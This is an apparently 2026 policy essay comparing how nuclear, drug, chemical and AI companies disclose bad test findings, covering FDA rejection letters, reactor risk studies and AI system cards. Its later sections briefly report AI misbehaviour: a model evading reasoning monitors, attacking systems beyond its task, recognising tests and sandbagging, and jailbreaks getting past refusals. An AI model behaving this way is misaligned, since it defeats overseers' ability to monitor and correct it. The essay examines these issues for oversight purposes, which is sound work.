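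But a warning is more valuable if it applies to many products instead of one. Suppose rivals will match the payroll result in four months, and the developer needs three months to build its filters. If the developer announces the result at once, hospitals and banks have four months to strengthen their networks, rather than the one month they would have if it waited for the system card.

In 2004 the FDA combined data from 24 trials of nine antidepressants in children and teenagers. About 4 percent of the patients on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2 percent of those on a placebo. The agency then required a warning on every antidepressant, including those whose makers had found no problem. It could do so because it already had data from several companies. No American agency has comparable data on AI models, so a developer that reports a bad result may be the only one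 that looks dangerous.

### Who pays for a catastrophe

Nuclear utilities also have insurers, who study the plants because they might have to pay for an accident. In the 1950s, companies were reluctant to build reactors because a single accident could cost more than they or their insurers could pay. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry has to pay and makes all operators share the cost.

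Each reactor site buys $500 million of private insurance. If damage to the public exceeds that, every large reactor in the country contributes an equal amount, up to about $158 million. With 95 reactors in the scheme, that adds about $15 billion. A 5 percent surcharge brings the total to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Above that limit, Congress decides whether to provide more.

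Suppose an accident cost the public $5 billion. The site's insurers would pay the first $500 million, and reactor owners would split the remaining $4.5 billion, at about $47 million per reactor. A company with 20 reactors would owe roughly $950 million even if the accident happened at a competitor's plant. Utilities therefore have a strong financial reason to care how carefully their competitors operate.

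In exchange for the limit, operators accept all liability for nuclear damage and give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release. Supporters say this gets money to victims faster. Insurers had money ready for families near Three Mile Island by the time the governor recommended that some of them leave, and eventually paid about $71 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Critics call the limit a subsidy. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has cost the public more than $90 billion. In the United States, the limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide who paid the rest.

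In a prospectus passage quoted by Nolan, Anthropic told investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" could cover. Nuclear power was in a similar position in 1957. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) observes that government schemes for nuclear accidents imply that private insurance can't cover the whole loss alone.

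A shared pool would be harder to build for AI because AI has so few frontier developers. Five companies paying $158 million each, plus $500 million of insurance, would raise about $1.3 billion, not much more than SB 53's property-damage threshold for a catastrophe. To match the nuclear total, each company would have to promise about $3 billion, which the largest could afford. A $1 trillion disaster would require about $200 billion from each.

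*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) nevertheless proposes a version for AI, with compulsory insurance and a liability limit. Trout argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, and that a premium would make them pay for some of it in advance. Insurers would also have to investigate how accidents might happen, because they would have almost no past claims to go by. Nuclear insurers already send specialist engineers into plants and share their reports and recommendations with the operators. But insurers inspecting an AI company would have to rely on the same immature tests as everyone else, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* warns of disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident".

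Without such insurance, the public also lacks a premium that could help it estimate the risk. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million, or 0.22 percent of the $500 million in cover. To break even on premiums alone, insurers must expect to pay the equivalent of a full claim at each site no more than once in about 450 years. The premium gives little information about the largest disasters, because the policy pays at most $500 million, but it reflects an estimate by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate the risk.

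Without inspection, outsiders have to rely more on what developers publish. In most kinds of insurance, an insurer can refuse to pay a company that lied to get its policy, which gives the company a reason to be honest with at least one outsider. An AI developer without such a policy can choose who examines its models and how much they see. Outsiders therefore need more detail in its system card, such as how many attempts the testers made, what tools they had and what they couldn't check. They would still need this if insurance were compulsory, because insurers have no duty to publish their inspection reports.

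### What new law could change

The table separates the obstacles that lawmakers created, or could remove, from those that come with the technology.

| Difference from the older industries | Origin | What law could do |
|---|---|---|
| No agency can routinely demand test results or order a pause | Law | Create these powers, with or without a full license |
| No insurer inspects developers for catastrophic risk | Mostly law | Require insurance, though the largest losses would exceed it |
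| Models have many uses and are easy to copy | Technology | Restrict the release of weights, but not recall copies |
| The dangerous ability is also the useful one | Technology | Limit who can use it |
| Models change within months | Technology | Shorten deadlines and base them on events |
| Rivals soon match a dangerous result | Mostly technology | Slow them down with controls on AI chips, and warn everyone early |

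The first two rows matter most to anyone who wants to copy the nuclear or drug rules, because those rules depend on a regulator that can insist on answers. Congress could create such a regulator without any scientific advance, as it did for nuclear power. A new law can only reduce the consequences of the other four rows. Even a regulator with the NRC's full powers would receive findings about models that might be obsolete by the end of the year, and some of those findings would apply equally to foreign models outside its authority.

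## Do companies describe bad findings accurately when left to themselves?

Drug companies' accounts of their own failures are unusually easy to check, because when the FDA rejects a drug it explains why in a complete response letter to the company. Until 2025 the FDA normally kept the letter confidential unless it later approved the drug, so patients and investors had to rely on the company's press release, if there was one. But FDA researchers could read both and count what the companies had left out.

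### Sixty-one rejection letters

In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), Peter Lurie, then an associate commissioner at the FDA, and five colleagues examined 61 letters that the agency's drug center sent between August 2008 and June 2013. They included only the first letter about each application, according to The Rheumatologist. They looked for the companies' announcements on company websites, elsewhere online and in the SEC's database of filings.

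The FDA researchers broke each letter and press release into separate statements and sorted these into seven broad subjects and 64 narrower ones. For example, if the FDA thought a drug was unsafe, ineffective and badly manufactured, that made three statements (Gaffney, 2015, *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*). A statement in a letter counted as matched if the press release covered the same issue. The test was generous, since a company could pass it with a phrase about a problem the FDA had described at length.

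Companies' press releases gave none of the FDA's reasons for 24 of the 61 rejections. Companies issued no press release after 11 of the rejection letters (18 percent), and after another 13 (21 percent) they issued one that matched nothing in the letter. The FDA made about 11 statements per letter on average, and the median press release matched one of them, according to Clinical Informatics News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015).

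| Content of the FDA's letters | Number | Matched in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements about whether the drug works | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters asking for a new trial | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting more deaths among treated patients | 7 | 1 (14%) |

Companies were most open about requests for a new trial, but they still did not mention 13 of the 32. A new trial would have been hard to run in secret. Clinical Informatics News also suggested that a request for one makes a rejection look a little better, because the company can say it knows what to do next.

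The 14 percent figure is the most widely quoted and probably the least useful. In *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, Karst and Torrente (2015) objected that the study didn't show how many of the 687 statements were material or how many of the companies had to report to the SEC. A company that announced the two gravest problems out of 11 would have scored only 18 percent, though its investors might have learned all they needed. Companies mentioned 33 rejections in both a press release and an SEC filing, and in seven of those cases the filing contained more of the FDA's reasons. Karst and Torrente also suspected the FDA's motives, because it had been considering publishing the letters since 2010 and the study supported doing so. Because the letters stayed confidential, outsiders couldn't check how the researchers had sorted them.

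These are reasonable objections to the overall percentage, but they don't explain the bottom row of the table. More deaths among treated patients can be due to chance, especially in a small trial, and a company could have said so in its press release. In six of the seven cases, the press release didn't mention the deaths.

The study is much better evidence that companies leave things out than that they lie. Lurie said the information in the press releases was "typically accurate", according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Pharma needs to be more upfront about FDA drug rejections* (2015). The FDA went further than Lurie when it cited the study in 2025, claiming that companies "often misrepresent" its reasons for rejecting drugs. Similarly, someone could check every sentence in an AI system card, find them all true, and still miss the worst result because the company left it out.

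### Refuse-to-file letters

The FDA can also turn an application away before reviewing it. It spends up to 60 days checking whether the application is complete enough to review, and sends a refuse-to-file letter if it isn't. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) covers 103 of these letters, about 98 of the 2,475 eligible applications that companies submitted from 2008 through 2017.

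Companies announce nearly nine in ten of their new drug applications, but they disclosed only 16 of the 103 letters in press releases or SEC filings. None published a full letter. They disclosed 35 of the 644 reasons the FDA gave, or 5 percent, even counting partial mentions. Companies that disclosed a letter typically took five days to do so. By July 2019, 66 of the letters were still secret.

Having public shareholders made a large difference. Companies whose shares traded in the United States disclosed 14 of their 42 letters, while privately owned companies disclosed 1 of 35, and the company that disclosed it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Companies with fewer than 1,250 employees disclosed about twice as many letters as larger ones, as one would expect if companies were judging whether each refusal was material. If AI developers behave similarly, OpenAI's postponement of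 its listing has probably left the public with less information. But listed companies also left two-thirds of their letters undisclosed.

### The FDA publishes its letters

On July 10, 2025, the FDA put online more than 200 complete response letters for drugs it had since approved. Most were already public, according to *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (Wicks and Butler, 2025). In September, the FDA took the more important step of releasing 89 letters about drugs it had not approved and promising to publish new letters promptly. It would remove trade secrets but leave in the companies' names. One stated aim was to ensure that companies gave investors "complete and contextualized information".

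The FDA has only intermittently kept its promise to publish rejection letters. It stopped in April 2026, after a drug company petitioned against the practice, and resumed on July 10 with 14 letters. In November, Liu reported what looked like another pause. But according to Hobbs (2026) in *Watchdog Wednesday*, the FDA rejected a lung cancer drug from Summit Therapeutics on November 13 and Capricor's cell therapy a week later, and had posted both letters on its website by December 2. A company that receives a letter now can't be sure how soon the public will see it.

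One problem is that the FDA began publishing the letters without clear legal authority. CSPI (2026), a consumer group that favors publication, acknowledges that the FDA had previously said it would have to change its regulations first, because publishing a letter reveals that the company has applied for approval. As of July, the FDA planned to propose such a change in October, according to *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (Eglovitch, 2026). It has also asked Congress for explicit authority.

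An unnamed drug company has petitioned the FDA to warn companies before publishing their rejection letters and give them 10 days to object, according to BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA’s trove of rejection letters*. Its lawyers also argued that the agency should "immediately cease publishing" the letters (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). PhRMA, the industry's main trade group, has been milder, supporting more transparency as long as the FDA works with companies on what to remove.

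In BioSpace's *Wall Street the Main Beneficiary of FDA’s Real-Time CRL Disclosures*, Rachel Turow, a lawyer at Skadden, questioned whether a public health agency should be releasing complete response letters (CRLs), which explain why it did not approve a drug, in real time for investors. She also called the early redactions "somewhat inconsistent and haphazard". Careful redaction is expensive, and Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, cited the staff it would require as a reason for not publishing the letters then.

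The request for ten days' notice seems easy to grant, since the wait is short compared with the years the FDA used to withhold such letters, and a company is better able than the FDA to spot its own trade secrets. The European Medicines Agency, the FDA's counterpart in the European Union, already asks companies to justify each proposed redaction and then decides itself. It also publishes its reasons for refusing a drug, and the drug industry there evidently still functions.

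### What companies say now

Nobody appears to have repeated Lurie's count since the FDA began publishing its rejection letters. Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, had the impression that companies were giving more detail, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*. In February 2026, Disc Medicine announced that the FDA had rejected its drug and released the letter at the same time. Law firms have begun telling clients to expect publication. Debevoise's *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters* (2026) advises companies to avoid vague or promotional wording, because investors may soon compare it with the FDA's.

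When the FDA declined to approve Ascelia Pharma's contrast agent for liver scans in mid-2026, the company at first said only that the agency wanted more clinical data and product documentation. Days after the FDA posted its rejection letter, Ascelia issued a much fuller account, PharmaVoice reported. The FDA had thought that a second reading of the trial's images might be biased because of how the company trained the new readers. Ascelia replied that the readers were independent and had never seen the earlier results. The public got both sides of this technical argument only after the FDA had published its own.

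Publishing a regulator's letter doesn't always add much. The FDA removed so much from its letter to Galderma, which makes a competitor to Botox, that the company's press release was more informative.

A company's account of an FDA decision can differ greatly from the FDA's own, as Corcept Therapeutics' did. On December 31, 2025, Corcept (2025) announced that the FDA had rejected relacorilant, its drug for the hormonal disorder Cushing's syndrome. It said the agency had acknowledged that one large trial, GRACE, met its main goal and that a second, GRADIENT, provided "confirmatory evidence". The chief executive was "surprised and disappointed".

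The letter the FDA (2026) published a month later gives a different impression. The agency agreed that GRACE had met its goal but thought the result probably overstated the benefit, because fewer than half of the patients with high blood pressure had reached the stage that compared the drug with a placebo. In GRADIENT, which failed, blood pressure fell by only 0.85 points more on the drug than on the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA also wrote that it had told Corcept several times, before the company applied, "to expect significant review issues".

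The published letter was an updated version, so the one Corcept summarized in December may have differed. But the warnings came from meetings Corcept had attended. Its shares had already halved on news of the rejection. On the day the letter became public, they were down about another 12 percent by early afternoon, according to prices in Fierce Biotech's *Corcept submitted lead asset for approval despite FDA flagging risk*. Investors evidently thought the company had left out something important.

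Shareholders sued Corcept in February. Their complaint, posted by the law firm BLB&G (2026), quotes the FDA's letter as evidence of what the company knew. Without the letter, they would have had trouble learning about the warnings, let alone proving them. They could still lose, since Sanofi won a similar case after not disclosing the FDA's doubts. But Labaton's *In re Corcept Therapeutics Incorporated Securities Litigation* says Corcept also repeatedly told investors that the drug was "approaching approval". A court may find that harder to excuse than silence.

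In January 2026 the SEC fined two former executives of Spero Therapeutics for repeatedly claiming that an antibiotic had met its goals in a late-stage trial, although the FDA had told them otherwise. They neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing.

### Sarepta, FirstEnergy and DuPont

The letter studies cover only drugs. No similar count exists for nuclear or chemical companies, so the best evidence on them comes from individual scandals. These show how companies conceal bad findings but not how often they do it, because undiscovered cases are missing.

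Sarepta Therapeutics told its regulator about a patient's death but was slow to tell anyone else. In June 2025 a 51-year-old man died of liver failure after receiving the company's experimental gene therapy for a form of limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Two teenagers had already died of liver failure after treatment with Elevidys, Sarepta's approved gene therapy for a related disease, which uses the same type of virus to carry the gene. Sarepta reported the man's death to the FDA that month. On July 16 it announced about 500 layoffs and a pause in most of its limb-girdle research, and its executives took questions on a call with investors without mentioning the death. The shares rose the next day. On July 18, after journalists reported the death and Sarepta confirmed it, the shares fell by about 36 percent. The chief executive, Doug Ingram, argued that the death had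 not been material to the subjects of the call.

Ingram's defense has some basis, because the man had taken a different drug from the one that earned most of Sarepta's revenue. But the fall in the share price suggests that investors disagreed, and parents deciding whether to give their sons Elevidys had even more reason than investors to want the news.

FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant, misled its regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In August 2001, after cracks appeared in the reactor lids of similar plants, the NRC wanted the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. FirstEnergy preferred to wait for its next refueling shutdown, in the spring. In letters that autumn, it assured the NRC that its earlier inspections had been thorough, although deposits of boric acid had hidden part of the lid. The NRC compromised and let the reactor run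 until February 16, 2002. In March, workers found a hole about the size of a football, where acid had eaten through roughly six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding in the reactor's cooling water.

In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that its employees had knowingly given the NRC false information, and agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. This happened under the strictest disclosure system of the three industries. The NRC could have ordered the reactor to shut down, and its staff had drafted an order to do so, but the agency relied on the company's description of the reactor's lid.

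DuPont did not tell the EPA or the public what it knew about PFOA, the chemical it used to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. By 1981 the company had evidence that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus, and during the 1980s it detected the chemical in local drinking water. The EPA alleged that DuPont should have reported both findings under section 8(e), the duty to disclose substantial risks. The agency learned of them about 20 years later, largely because Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont for a farmer whose cattle were dying, obtained the company's internal records and sent them to the government.

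DuPont settled in December 2005 without admitting liability. It paid a $10.25 million penalty, then the largest the EPA had obtained in an administrative case, and promised another $6.25 million for environmental projects. DuPont's sales that year were about $27 billion, so the whole settlement equaled roughly five hours of sales. A company that weighed such a penalty against the cost of cleaning up the water, and thought it might never be caught, would have little financial reason to report.

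### A second account of AI tests

Most of these companies had someone who could eventually contradict them, but AI developers usually don't. Nobody could do Lurie's study for AI, because researchers would have the system cards but no letters from a regulator to compare them with.

Some AI developers do publish embarrassing findings. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 included advice from Apollo Research, an outside tester, against releasing an early version of the model. OpenAI has published many accounts of its agents misbehaving. These developers may well be more candid than the average drug company. But Lurie could count the 687 statements that drug companies might have disclosed, whereas nobody outside an AI developer knows how many bad results it has had.

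An independent record would be an account of the test by someone the developer doesn't control. Its writer needs the raw data, or the account can only repeat what the developer says. Corcept, for example, reanalyzed its failed trial and found that in a subgroup of 33 patients, the drug lowered blood pressure by 10.4 points more than the placebo did. The result was just significant by the usual standard, but the analysis left out 12 of the 33 because of missing data. When the FDA's reviewers used another method to fill the gaps, which they could not have done from a summary, the difference shrank to 4.9 points and was no longer significant.

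The same thing could happen in the payroll example. Suppose the developer excludes four of 20 attempts because the test network crashed, and reports that its model succeeded in four of the 16 valid attempts, below the threshold of five. Someone with the logs of all 20 might find that the model had reached the payroll server before each crash, which would bring the total to eight successes in 20 attempts. Every statement in the developer's report would still be true under its definition of "valid".

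Developers could deposit such logs with an outside body as soon as each test ended. This would cost little and would at least prevent them from losing or editing the evidence later. FirstEnergy had videotapes of its earlier inspections, and the NRC could have learned more about the lid from them than from the company's letters. Someone would still have to look at the logs, and the deposit would not include tests the developer hadn't admitted running.

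The record also needs a publication date that the developer can't move. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) describes changes proposed by Gabriela Lenarczyk of the University of Copenhagen and colleagues. Their proposals would suit AI fairly well. The FDA would publish each letter by a fixed deadline and set standards for what it removes. Companies would identify the exact lines they want removed and explain why. If the redactions made a letter unreadable, the FDA would publish a short, neutral summary of its reasons for not approving the drug. A summary like this could be especially useful for AI, because a report on biological weapons might need as much redaction as Galderma's letter. Readers could still learn whether the model crossed its threshold and whether the tester agreed with the developer's conclusion.

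It is less clear who would write the record. Developers write the reports that the EU's AI Office receives on each of the most capable models. The US testing program that President Trump ordered in June 2026 could produce independent findings if the government's testers published them, but developers can decline to take part. METR's separate report on the Hugging Face breach is the closest equivalent so far to a published FDA letter.

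An AI developer can stop inviting a private tester like METR if the tester embarrasses it, whereas a drug company can't choose another regulator after a harsh letter from the FDA. A contract could reduce this problem by guaranteeing the tester access for several years and letting it publish without the developer's approval, after a short period for redactions. But the developer would still choose the tester, unless a law required developers of the most capable models to admit one that someone else had picked.

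## Can a capability result be stated as a risk?

Suppose an independent tester confirms that the model in the payroll example succeeded in eight of its 20 attempts. Nobody has hidden anything, but a hospital that reads the report still can't tell how likely it is to lose its patient records.

The nuclear, drug, chemical and AI industries publish similar-looking numbers, but only the nuclear and drug figures are risks in the ordinary sense. The nuclear engineers' "1 in 20,000" is the chance of core damage per reactor per year, and it took decades of frustrating work to produce, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. When a drug company reports that 2 percent of patients had a heart attack, readers can compare that with the rate among patients who took a placebo. The 25 miles in a chemical plant's worst-case scenario is a distance with no probability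 attached. The AI developer's 40 percent is a success rate per attempt at an artificial task.

### How engineers calculate the chance of a meltdown

Meltdowns are too rare for a count to give a reliable rate, so engineers break an accident into steps that happen more often and lay them out in an event tree. The NRC's *Event tree* describes this as a diagram that starts with something going wrong and branches each time a safety system works or fails, until every path ends in a safe recovery or core damage.

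Suppose a plant loses grid power once every 25 years on average. It has two emergency generators, and each fails to start one time in 50. If both fail, the crew has a few hours to restore power, and one time in five it fails to do so. If the generators fail independently, both fail in one outage out of 2,500, and the yearly chance of core damage by this route is 1/25 × 1/2,500 × 1/5, or about 1 in 310,000.

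But a flood could reach both generators, or both could run on the same bad fuel. Suppose both generators fail in one outage out of 500 once engineers allow for such shared faults.

| What happens after the grid fails | Calculation | Chance per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one generator starts | 1/25 × 499/500 | About 1 in 25 | Safe |
| Both generators fail and the crew restores power | 1/25 × 1/500 × 4/5 | About 1 in 16,000 | Safe |
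| Both generators fail and the crew doesn't restore power | 1/25 × 1/500 × 1/5 | About 1 in 63,000 | Core damage |

The shared faults make this accident five times as likely, even if each generator still starts 49 times out of 50.

A full probabilistic risk assessment adds up very many such paths, including pipe breaks and fires. To calculate the chance that a system fails, engineers draw a fault tree, which works backward from the failure to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. They also have to decide what counts as working. An NRC training course, *Risk-Informed Regulation for Technical Staff*, gives the example of a system that needs two of its three pumps. In a recent assessment, the NRC listed a probability for each basic event, such as a pump failing to start, with an uncertainty range.

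### The Reactor Safety Study

The US government published the first full assessment of this kind in October 1975. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, had begun it in 1972 to advise Congress on renewing the Price-Anderson Act, the nuclear liability law. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, led the work. Peach Bottom was one of the nuclear plants his team studied, as Bartel (2016) notes in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*. Operators later slept in the control room there, a failure that would have been hard to include in a fault tree.

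Most people learned the results of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) from a short executive summary. The study included questions and answers for general readers, such as whether a reactor could explode like an atom bomb. It estimated a chance of about 1 in a million a year that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people, roughly the same as the chance that a meteorite would. The NRC's press release added that a person living near a plant had a 1 in 5 billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident.

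Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, complained about the summary, and in 1977 the agency asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In September 1978 the group reported that the summary described the study poorly, understated the harm an accident could do and gave readers too much confidence in the numbers. The summary's comparisons counted people who would die soon after an accident but not those who would die of cancer years later.

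Lewis's group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. But it was sure that the study had "greatly understated" the possible error, because the data were often thin, some of the statistical methods were questionable, and nobody knew how to quantify shared faults like the flooded generators. It also found that the study's staff had evaded some good criticisms of the draft. Even so, the group called the method the best available wherever there were enough data.

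The NRC accepted these findings on January 18, 1979, in a policy statement that its chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. The agency withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. Staff could still use the study's method to compare designs or rank possible accidents, but they could estimate an absolute probability only with adequate data and either a stated uncertainty or cautious assumptions. From then on, the agency would include the criticism when it sent the study to anyone who asked for it.

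The study could be checked against very little operating experience. *Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie* (1979) gives the total as about 440 reactor-years of commercial operation. With no meltdowns, a record that short could rule out only meltdown rates above about 1 in 150 per reactor per year, so it was equally consistent with the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 and with a rate ten times higher.

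Ten weeks after the policy statement, the core at Three Mile Island partly melted. If the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 had been right, American reactors would have had only about a 2 percent chance of such an accident by then. One accident can't prove an estimate wrong, but the NRC's researchers reached a much higher figure in 1982. Rasmussen's team had been better at working out how a reactor could fail than at calculating how often it would. According to the American Nuclear Society, the accident restored the study's reputation because the team had identified key weaknesses that led to it.

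### What a control group adds

Drug researchers can measure a risk directly because they can count the harm among the people in a trial. Suppose 24 of 1,000 patients taking a new drug have heart attacks, compared with 10 of 1,000 taking a placebo. The drug appears to cause 14 extra heart attacks per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 25. If 100,000 similar people take the drug for the same length of time, doctors can expect roughly 300 to 2,500 extra heart attacks.

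Without the placebo group, nobody could tell whether 24 heart attacks was a lot. The researchers also choose in advance how often they will accept a false alarm when the drug has no effect, usually 5 percent of the time.

The closest equivalent in AI is an uplift study. Researchers give some volunteers, chosen at random, an AI model and the others only ordinary tools, such as a search engine, then compare how well the two groups do on a task to see what the model adds. But the volunteers grow something harmless in a laboratory, so the study measures help with only one part of a crime that few people attempt. Researchers can't multiply the result by the number of future users, as was possible with the heart attacks.

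### Scores, experts and "cannot rule out"

Most capability evaluations have no control group. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on September 3, illustrates the kind of results they produce without one.

The simplest capability result is a score. In one internal test, Astra broke through 10 of 22 pieces of software similar to those in OpenAI's own systems, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, broke through one. This is a large improvement, but the score means little to anyone who doesn't know how hard the 22 were to break through.

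Developers often compare their models with experts. The nonprofit SecureBio had 36 virologists answer questions about laboratory experiments that had gone wrong, and their average score was 22 percent. OpenAI set its threshold at 31 percent, about the level that the best fifth of the virologists reached. Astra scored 56 percent. It therefore outscored most of the virologists on a written test set by virologists, but this doesn't show whether a beginner using Astra could grow a virus.

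Whether a model reaches a threshold can depend on how its refusals are scored. On 60 questions about the hands-on skills needed to make biological weapons, OpenAI's threshold was 80 percent, based on experts' most common answers. Astra scored 63 percent, but it refused to answer many questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 percent. A score that reflected the model's real knowledge would probably be between these two figures, so it could be above or below the threshold.

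For three new tests of biological design, OpenAI set its thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it admitted each time that choosing a threshold was difficult. Tests can also be faulty. In a test that OpenAI is retiring, early versions of the model inferred from the name of a computer setting that only one of five answers could be right. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspects that some of the flaws were in the model's training data.

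When the evidence is alarming but incomplete, a developer may say only that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability. This means its tests have not shown that the model lacks the ability. A developer could use the phrase whether it thought the chance that the model had the ability was 10 percent or 90 percent. The phrase is still useful as a trigger for safeguards, since a developer that waited for certainty would add them too late.

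### From a score to a probability of harm

An event tree for AI misuse would need at least six steps.

| Step | Can anyone estimate its chance? |
|---|---|
| Someone decides to attempt the harm | Roughly for cybercrime, from police and insurance records; barely for biological weapons, because attempts are so rare |
| They get the model to help | Partly; testers can measure how often known jailbreaks work, but not unknown ones |
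| The model does as well on a real target as in the test | Partly, by testing it on real software and realistic networks |
| The attackers manage the parts the model can't do | Partly, through uplift studies |
| The victim's defenses fail | Often for computer networks, from authorized break-in tests |
| The damage becomes catastrophic | Poorly, because there are few or no past cases |

Suppose that 200 criminal groups a year try to use the payroll model, one in ten gets past its filters, and the model succeeds 40 percent of the time against a weak test network. Suppose also that one company in four has a network that weak, and that one break-in in 100 causes a catastrophe. For simplicity, assume the groups can do everything else themselves. Multiplying 200 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.01 gives 0.02 catastrophes a year, or one every 50 years on average.

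Only one of those five numbers, the 40 percent, came from the evaluation, and with 20 attempts the true rate could be anywhere from 19 to 64 percent. The other four are guesses. If each guess could be three times too high or too low, and the errors are unrelated, the answer could plausibly lie anywhere between one catastrophe in about 450 years and one in six years. If all four guesses were wrong by that much in the same direction, the range would run from one in 4,000 years to more than one a year. A developer that published "1 in 50" without a range would repeat the mistake of the 1975 summary.

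It could still use the calculation to make comparisons, as the NRC told its staff to do with theirs. If the next model succeeds 80 percent of the time and nothing else changes, the risk doubles, whatever the true values of the four guessed numbers are. A filter that lets through one group in 20 instead of one in 10 halves the risk.

But other things often do change. A model that is better at hacking may attract more criminals and may also be harder to supervise. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning that Astra writes down as it works. According to the system card, Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there, and can sometimes evade the monitors when testers tell it to. If more dangerous models are also harder to monitor, developers can't treat the two problems as independent, just as engineers couldn't with the generators.

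Refusal rates need similar care because an attacker can try many times. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). If every jailbreak had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, a criminal who tried 20 of them would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. In practice the attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards that could block the answer or close the account. But a persistent attacker's success rate still matters more than the rate for a single request, and the system card does include tests that allow many attempts.

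A model could also cause harm without a criminal's involvement. The chance that the model does something nobody authorized would then replace the first two steps. OpenAI set up tempting targets around very hard hacking problems to see whether its models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the problem. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did.

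It is hard to know how far to trust such a figure, because AI models can sometimes recognize when they are being tested and may then behave differently. A model might behave more cautiously than usual and look safer than it is, or do less than it could and look less capable. Drug researchers have a similar problem, since patients who know they have taken a medicine may feel better for that reason alone. They solve it by not telling patients whether they got the drug or a placebo. AI developers can make their tests more realistic but can't be sure that a model won't recognize them as tests. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

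### What a good report would contain

If developers can't give a trustworthy probability of harm, they can at least describe their tests well enough for others to judge the tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for this in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which they wrote after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. It lists 28 things that a report on a test of a model's chemical or biological capabilities should contain, and a report gets full, half or no credit for each.

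The list starts with the threat the test is meant to assess and a sample question. It then covers the number of questions, how graders marked the answers, the model version tested, which safeguards were on and how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. The developer should also report the uncertainty in the score and the number of runs. It should say how human experts performed on the test, or explain why a human comparison wouldn't make sense.

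A report should also state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether the developer chose those scores before the test. In one of the paper's examples, science undergraduates score 60 percent on a multiple-choice test of laboratory skills. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks expert skills, because real laboratory work is much harder than the test, but a model that scores higher may lack them too. An easy test is therefore good for ruling out an ability but poor for showing that a model has it.

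The last group of items is about judgment. The developer should state what evidence would have changed its conclusion, what it expects from models in the near future, how long its staff had to study the results before release, and whether there were any notable disagreements. The study time is revealing because a developer that released a model the day after testing ended can't have thought about the results for long.

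If a detail would help someone build a weapon, the developer can give it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about it. McCaslin and colleagues think the standard would be fairly easy to extend to hacking. In the payroll example, the developer would then have to report that the filters were off, what tools the model had, how uncertain its success rate was and when the company had set the threshold.

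STREAM measures only the quality of the report. A developer could get full marks for carefully describing a bad test, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the scores to judge whether a model is safe. A developer could also satisfy all 28 items without giving a probability of harm.

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should report test results both with and without safeguards, because either result alone can mislead. Suppose the payroll model succeeds eight times with its filters off and once with them on. If the developer published only the result with filters on, the model would look harmless, although anyone who stole it could remove the filters. Publishing only the other result would leave readers unable to tell whether the filters worked.

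Having both results also helps a developer decide how to release a model. If the model has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses to use them, it may be safe to offer over the internet but not to publish for download. If it has no dangerous abilities but answers every dangerous question, it may be safe to release, but the developer needs better filters before its next model.

When Bowen and colleagues reviewed company practice, Google had tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, and Meta had summed up its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one vague sentence. OpenAI did better, reporting results for its o1 model from before and after safeguards were added. Bowen and colleagues would require companies to give approved government bodies the pre-safeguard results, even if the public gets less.

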